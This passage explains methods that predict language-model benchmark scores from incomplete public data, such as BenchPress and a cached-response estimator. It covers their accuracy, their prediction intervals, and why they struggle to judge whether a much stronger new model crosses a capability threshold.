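BenchPress, a method by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, predicts whole benchmark scores without any answers on the target benchmark. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the table missing, and found that two numbers per model explain most of the differences between models. When they hid known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. If one ignores differences of up to five points, the predictions put 92% of pairs of models in the right order.

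BenchPress also gives each score a 90% prediction interval, calibrated on its past errors. The intervals keep their 90% coverage only if errors for new models resemble the past ones, which they might not after a large jump in capability.

### When the new model is stronger

A new threshold matters most when a model may be the first to cross it, but then the evaluator has no answers from a model above the threshold to compare it with. For example, the version of the cached-response method that Helm, Johnson and Priebe analyse in their proof gives a new model the score of the most similar older one, so it can never predict a score above the best in its records. If the best older model scored 45%, this version would always put a new model with 70% accuracy below the 50% threshold, however many questions the evaluator asked.

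The proof that this method eventually beats a plain sample assumes that, with enough older models in the records, some will be arbitrarily similar to the new one. This assumption is plausible for another fine-tuned copy of a popular model, but not for the first model of a new generation.

Methods that can predict scores higher than any on record still have to extrapolate. If every older model failed a question, the records don't show whether a slightly better model would solve it or whether it would take a much better one.

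FAQ's correction keeps its estimate unbiased in such cases, but the experiments provide little evidence of how much of the gain in precision would remain. Removing the newest half of the older models made the predictions more out of date, but the gain was still 3.3 to 3.6. That test used ordinary releases on a public leaderboard, whereas the jump from 26% to 94% in Hsu and Shekhar's experiments was simulated. A uniform random sample is safer for a model that may be far ahead of its predecessors, because the sample's precision doesn't depend on how closely the new model resembles the old ones.
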